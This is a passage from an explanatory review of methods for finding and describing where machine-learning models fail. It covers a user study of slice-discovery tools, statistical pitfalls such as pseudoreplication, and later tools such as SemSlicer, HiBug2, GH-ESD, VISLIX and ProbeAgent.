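The participants had the training of model developers, who are the intended users of most such tools, but they were not experts on the content of the images. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians or content moderators might interpret slices from their own fields differently, and perhaps describe them better. Subject expertise hardly matters for everyday photographs but would matter for chest X-rays.

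The study also covers one small model and five types of object. Each condition included all five types, so an easy type could not favour one algorithm much. But the study could not show whether Domino works well on giraffes and broccoli but badly on most other things.

Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their performance gaps are approximations, but say their findings held under every approximation method they tried. This supports their ranking of the conditions, but not the share of correct hypotheses, which ranged from 37% to 68% depending on the method.

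Ambiguous wording is another source of error. If a participant writes that the model misses stop signs "far away from the camera", someone has to decide what distance counts as far. The researchers' labelling guide made such decisions consistent, but another team could have chosen a different cutoff and found a different gap. The researchers suggest exploring a more formal language for hypotheses in future work.

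Their tests treated every hypothesis as an independent observation, a limitation they don't discuss. Each participant contributed up to four hypotheses per condition, and up to three hypotheses concerned the same slice. When three people write "broccoli on pizza", their hypotheses are all correct or all false, but the test counts them as three independent observations.

Statisticians call this pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) gives the example of ten rats, each tested on three days. Treating the results as 30 independent observations gives p = 0.045, but the same test statistic with the correct sample size gives p = 0.069. Positive correlation within a group usually makes false positives more common, though Lazic notes that the p-value can be either too low or too high.

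Domino's lead over the baseline would probably still be significant after correcting for similarity between answers about the same slice. In the extreme case, where the three answers about a slice are so alike that they count as one, each condition would have about 20 independent observations instead of 40 to 50. The 37-point difference would then be about 2.5 standard errors instead of almost four, which is still significant, but only barely. The true figure is hard to work out without the individual answers, because each participant also saw all three conditions, which cancels out some of the differences in skill between people.

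This kind of dependence probably means the interval for the correlation between coherence and correctness should be wider still, which makes it even harder to claim that coherence is uninformative about correctness.

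## How later tools check the failures they describe

Johnson and colleagues ended their paper by proposing tools that would lead to fewer false hypotheses. They did not test these proposals, but some match what participants had asked for. Several participants wanted to see how the model did on more than the 20 images in the slice. One wanted to retrieve other images from the dataset while writing a hypothesis, to check how good the hypothesis was.

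Johnson and colleagues suggest that algorithms should show users a more representative sample of each group. An algorithm could still use errors to find the group, then show images from it whether or not the model gets them right. In the example where the model is right on 90% of zebras with people, the user would see about nine successes for every failure.

The researchers also want users to test a hypothesis immediately, so they can revise it before anyone spends money on it. Most tools that help users gather evidence look for images similar to those that suggested the hypothesis. They propose retrieving counter-evidence instead, meaning images that fit the description but that the model gets right. They expect this to counteract confirmation bias.

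Counter-evidence could mislead people too. In the invented stop-sign example, the model finds the sign in 20 of 50 snowy photographs, so the hypothesis that it fails in snow is true. If a tool displayed ten of those successes, the user might reject the hypothesis. Users need to know the proportion of failures, which they can't get from a selection of successes or a selection of errors.

The last proposal is to let users steer the search, for instance by telling a clustering algorithm which images they consider similar. Existing algorithms run once, and the user then has to interpret the output.

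### Labelling every example

The most direct check is to find every example that fits a description and measure the model's accuracy on them. Johnson and colleagues considered this impractical to do by hand. *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, which cites their study, uses a language model instead. Its tool, SemSlicer, works on text rather than images. The user supplies the description, because SemSlicer doesn't look for failures itself.

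Suppose a developer suspects that a classifier labels harmless comments about Muslims as toxic. A keyword search for "muslim" or "islam" would miss comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. SemSlicer turns the developer's criterion into a yes-or-no question. In the most accurate automatic setup, GPT-4 answers the question for eight sample comments, and Flan-T5, a smaller and cheaper model, uses those answers as examples to label the whole dataset. The developer can then calculate the classifier's accuracy on all comments labeled "yes", including those it classified correctly.

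The researchers tested SemSlicer on 26 groups from four datasets that already had group labels. They used the F1 score, which reaches 100% only if the tool finds every member of a group and nothing else. The average was 71.6% for the automatic setup and 75.9% when a person helped write the question. The automatic setup's scores ranged from 97% for book reviews to 30% for comments about men. Some of the apparent mistakes were probably gaps in the original labels. The researchers inspected 40 comments counted as wrongly included and judged that 24 of them did belong.

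Labelling 6,000 comments for one group cost about $1.70 and took about 15 minutes. The researchers estimate that crowdworkers would have cost $432.

They then checked whether groups this imperfect could still reveal failures. According to the original labels, the models under test were significantly less accurate on seven of the 26 groups than on the dataset as a whole. SemSlicer's versions of the groups also showed significantly lower accuracy for all seven, with one false alarm, for hate-speech test cases about gay people. The model's accuracy was 70.6% on the true group, slightly above its overall 69.4%, but only 63.8% on the examples SemSlicer selected.

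This is encouraging, but seven groups is a small sample. A tool that missed one such group in five would still find all seven about 21% of the time. Statistical significance is also a weaker criterion than the one in the user study. Only one of the seven groups had a performance gap above 20 percentage points, and two had gaps of about 6 points.

SemSlicer can also help users work out what they mean. One researcher asked it for texts about gender and found that many of the results merely contained gendered pronouns. The researcher was actually interested in power imbalances, and SemSlicer produced three new groups on that subject in seven minutes. Participants in the 2023 study could not revise a description after seeing what else it covered.

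### Tags and coherence

*HiBug2* also labels the whole dataset, but before anyone has a hypothesis. A GPT model proposes attributes such as the object's colour, its pose or the amount of background clutter, and then tags every image. The tool searches combinations of tags, ignores those with fewer than ten images, and reports the ones where the tested model's performance is more than 0.2 below its overall performance.

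This method avoids the zebra problem because each average includes the images the model gets right. The tool therefore measures whether the model fails on a group, although its evaluation by four practitioners did not measure this.

A bigger concern is that some reported failures could be due to chance. For a small model that classifies five kinds of bear, HiBug2 reported 1,086 failing groups, each defined by three tags. If a model is 80% accurate and a combination of tags makes no difference to it, there is still about a 3% chance that it gets at most five out of ten images with those tags right. HiBug2 would report that as a failure. Among 10,000 such combinations, about 330 would be false alarms. Larger groups are less prone to this, but the rule doesn't adjust for the number of combinations searched.

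The groups contained useful information. The researchers retrained the bear model with about 500 extra images, chosen from the groups on which it did worst. Its accuracy on separate test images rose from 78.0% to 83.9%, compared with 81.7% when they added random images. This result supports the groups as a whole but doesn't confirm any particular group.

In another test, they retrained the model on 20 images of white, sitting teddy bears. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 88% on that group but fell from 83% to 79% on failing groups that shared neither tag. Johnson and colleagues had warned about this kind of side effect.

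Coherent slices are still a central aim of HiBug2, which cites the user study as evidence that clustering methods struggle to produce them. The study gives some support for this, but it also found that hypotheses were often false even when they fitted their slices well, and more coherent slices would not fix that problem.

Two other methods from 2026 use coherence in their search for slices. Manifold Compactness, presented at the AAAI conference, optimises coherence together with error, and CB-SLICE uses it to help rank slices. This is reasonable if the aim is to find slices people can describe. However, the misleading zebra slice would do well on both criteria, so neither criterion can replace a check of the wider group.

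### Starting from possible failures

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does not cite the user study but addresses the same problem. Its method, developed at Apple for models that locate objects in images, starts with descriptions of possible failures and then looks for evidence of them. A language model suggests conditions that are likely to cause failures, such as "bicycle at night". It also derives descriptions from captions of images in the dataset, to cover unusual conditions that nobody would anticipate.

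A second model, which can read both images and text, then looks at individual objects, including those the tested model got right, and answers whether each one fits the description. The method turns the answer into a matching score between 0 and 1:

$$c=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

Here $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the raw scores that the second model gives to the words "yes" and "no". If a description names a real cause of failure, errors should become more common as the matching score rises. To test this, the researchers take the objects with scores above 0.5, sort them by score and fit a straight line to the errors within a sliding window. They keep the description if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2, which means the error rate rises by more than 2 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in score.

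"Dumpsters that look like trucks" passed this test. "Very distant cars", which sounds just as plausible, failed because errors did not rise consistently with the score. The test was inconclusive for cars largely hidden by trees because there were too few of them.

A graded score is useful for vague descriptions, because nobody has to decide exactly how distant a car must be. But the slope does not measure a performance gap. If a model missed 60% of bicycles lying on the ground, and all of them fitted the description equally well, there would be no slope. Taking the steepest of many windows also favours chance results. Zhang and colleagues partly address this with an alternative test, which requires a strong and statistically significant rank correlation. It performed about as well as the original (an F1 score of 0.78 against 0.77), and the result held up after they corrected for testing many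 descriptions.

To evaluate GH-ESD, three experts defined 21 types of failure for object detection, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these and to 21 types for image segmentation. On the detection failures, an average of 73% of GH-ESD's ten best matches were correct, compared with 63% for HiBug2. GH-ESD produced 102 descriptions, while HiBug2 produced 3,666. A language model classified 74% of GH-ESD's descriptions as related to a known failure, compared with 36% of HiBug2's.

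These tests were easier than real use in one respect. The researchers replaced all predictions outside the listed failures with the right answers, which removed the unrelated errors that a real model makes. "Related" is also a loose standard, since a description can be related to a known failure and still be much too broad.

Zhang and colleagues found more practical evidence for one of the descriptions, "bicycle partially occluded by a person", by retraining a detector with extra weight on images that fitted it. Average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, reached 33.6 on bicycles, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on all the bicycle images.

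### Interactive checking

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) draws more directly on the user study, citing it for the points that slices are hard to interpret and that experts should be able to add their own knowledge. The tool therefore suggests an explanation for each slice, lets users edit it, and lets them create new slices by selecting an area on a map of the errors or typing a description.

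VISLIX analyses object detectors, which can miss an object or report one that isn't there. It represents each detection by the object and its surroundings, and clusters only the errors. It then adds nearby correct detections to estimate how often the model succeeds in similar situations. A correct detection is included if its distance to any error in the slice is less than the average distance from each error to its nearest neighbour.

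Suppose a slice holds eight missed cars that are on average 2 units from their nearest neighbour. A correctly detected car 1.5 units from one of them joins the slice, while one 3 units away does not. If 12 correct detections are close enough to join, VISLIX reports that the model found 12 of the 20 cars, or 60%.

This is better than showing errors alone, but it doesn't check everything that fits a description. The model may succeed on many images that fit the description but lie slightly further away. For example, in one of the tool's own use cases, an expert suspected that snow made a car detector worse, searched for cars in snow, and adjusted a slider until the results contained eight missed cars and five false detections. VISLIX reported that the model had found 27% of the cars in this slice and that 38% of its detections there were correct.

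Those percentages imply that the slice contained only three correct detections. Across all the validation images, the detector found 752 of 961 cars, or 78%. VISLIX searches written explanations, which it produces only for errors, so the search covered only errors. The model may have found many other cars in snow that were not close enough to join the slice. Snow may well be a problem, but testing the expert's hypothesis would require collecting the snowy photographs without regard to the model's predictions.

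Yan and colleagues evaluated the tool with six industry practitioners who had worked on driver assistance or autonomous driving. After a ten-minute tutorial, each practitioner used it for half an hour while thinking aloud. The practitioners found it easy to use, and some used it to spot mislabelled images. They also rated whether its explanations were correct for slices from detectors they had not analysed, agreeing with 65% of the explanations, disagreeing with 14% and remaining neutral on 21%.

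The practitioners' agreement suggests that most explanations were plausible, but, as in earlier evaluations, nobody measured the model's accuracy on the groups described. Retraining provided some indirect support. When the researchers trained a person detector further on images resembling eight slices the experts had saved, its average precision rose from 75.4% to about 78.6%, whereas further training on the original data reduced it to 72.7%.

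### Language models and agents

Descriptions of failures can also warn people when not to rely on a language model. In a 2023 experiment by other researchers, teaching people such descriptions did not make them more accurate at answering multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5's help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025).

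They first confirmed that there were failures worth teaching. They grouped questions by existing labels, such as the school subject or the mathematical skill required, and looked for groups where the model got at least a third of the questions wrong. Each group included every question with its label, so a few selected errors could not create a false pattern. On a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which contained 38% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which contained 11% of its errors.

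Stringham and colleagues then tested whether automatic methods could recover these known failures, in seven combinations of model and question set. The simplest method was to give GPT-4o all the wrongly answered questions and ask what they had in common. It came closest to the known failures in five of the seven cases. A method that also included correctly answered questions for contrast did worse than the simplest one in six of the seven cases when neither method had access to the tested model's reasoning.

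That result would surprise anyone who expects counter-evidence to help. However, the score measured only how well the methods recovered known failures, not how many false descriptions they produced. Comparing failures with successes might be more useful for ruling out false descriptions than for finding true ones.

Their user study measured how well people could use descriptions of failures to predict whether the model would get a question wrong. Teaching improved these predictions, even though it had not improved people's accuracy when they answered with the model's help. Both results can be true because someone can be right to distrust the model's answer and still not know the correct one. A test of whether descriptions help people should therefore measure the decision the descriptions are supposed to improve.

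More recent tools look for more evidence about each failure. ProbeLLM (February 2026) compares a language model's failures with nearby successes. ProbeAgent (November 2026) builds new tasks to see whether an error recurs. Annotators accepted 90.0% of ProbeAgent's descriptions and rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong ones, so they were not just approving anything plausible.

But even if annotators agree that a description fits the known failures, the model may not fail whenever the description applies. Suppose an AI agent fails on 12 spreadsheet tasks, all of which involve dates. An annotator could reasonably accept the description "spreadsheet tasks with dates" because it fits every failure. Yet the agent might complete 95% of all spreadsheet tasks with dates, and have failed on these 12 because they also involved two time zones.

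New tasks can expose the mistake if they vary everything the description leaves out. If they copy the original tasks too closely, they will also include the time zones, and the error will recur for a reason missing from the description. A single recurrence is also weak evidence of how often the agent fails. To estimate the performance gap, a developer would need many tasks with dates, chosen without regard to whether the agent succeeds on them.
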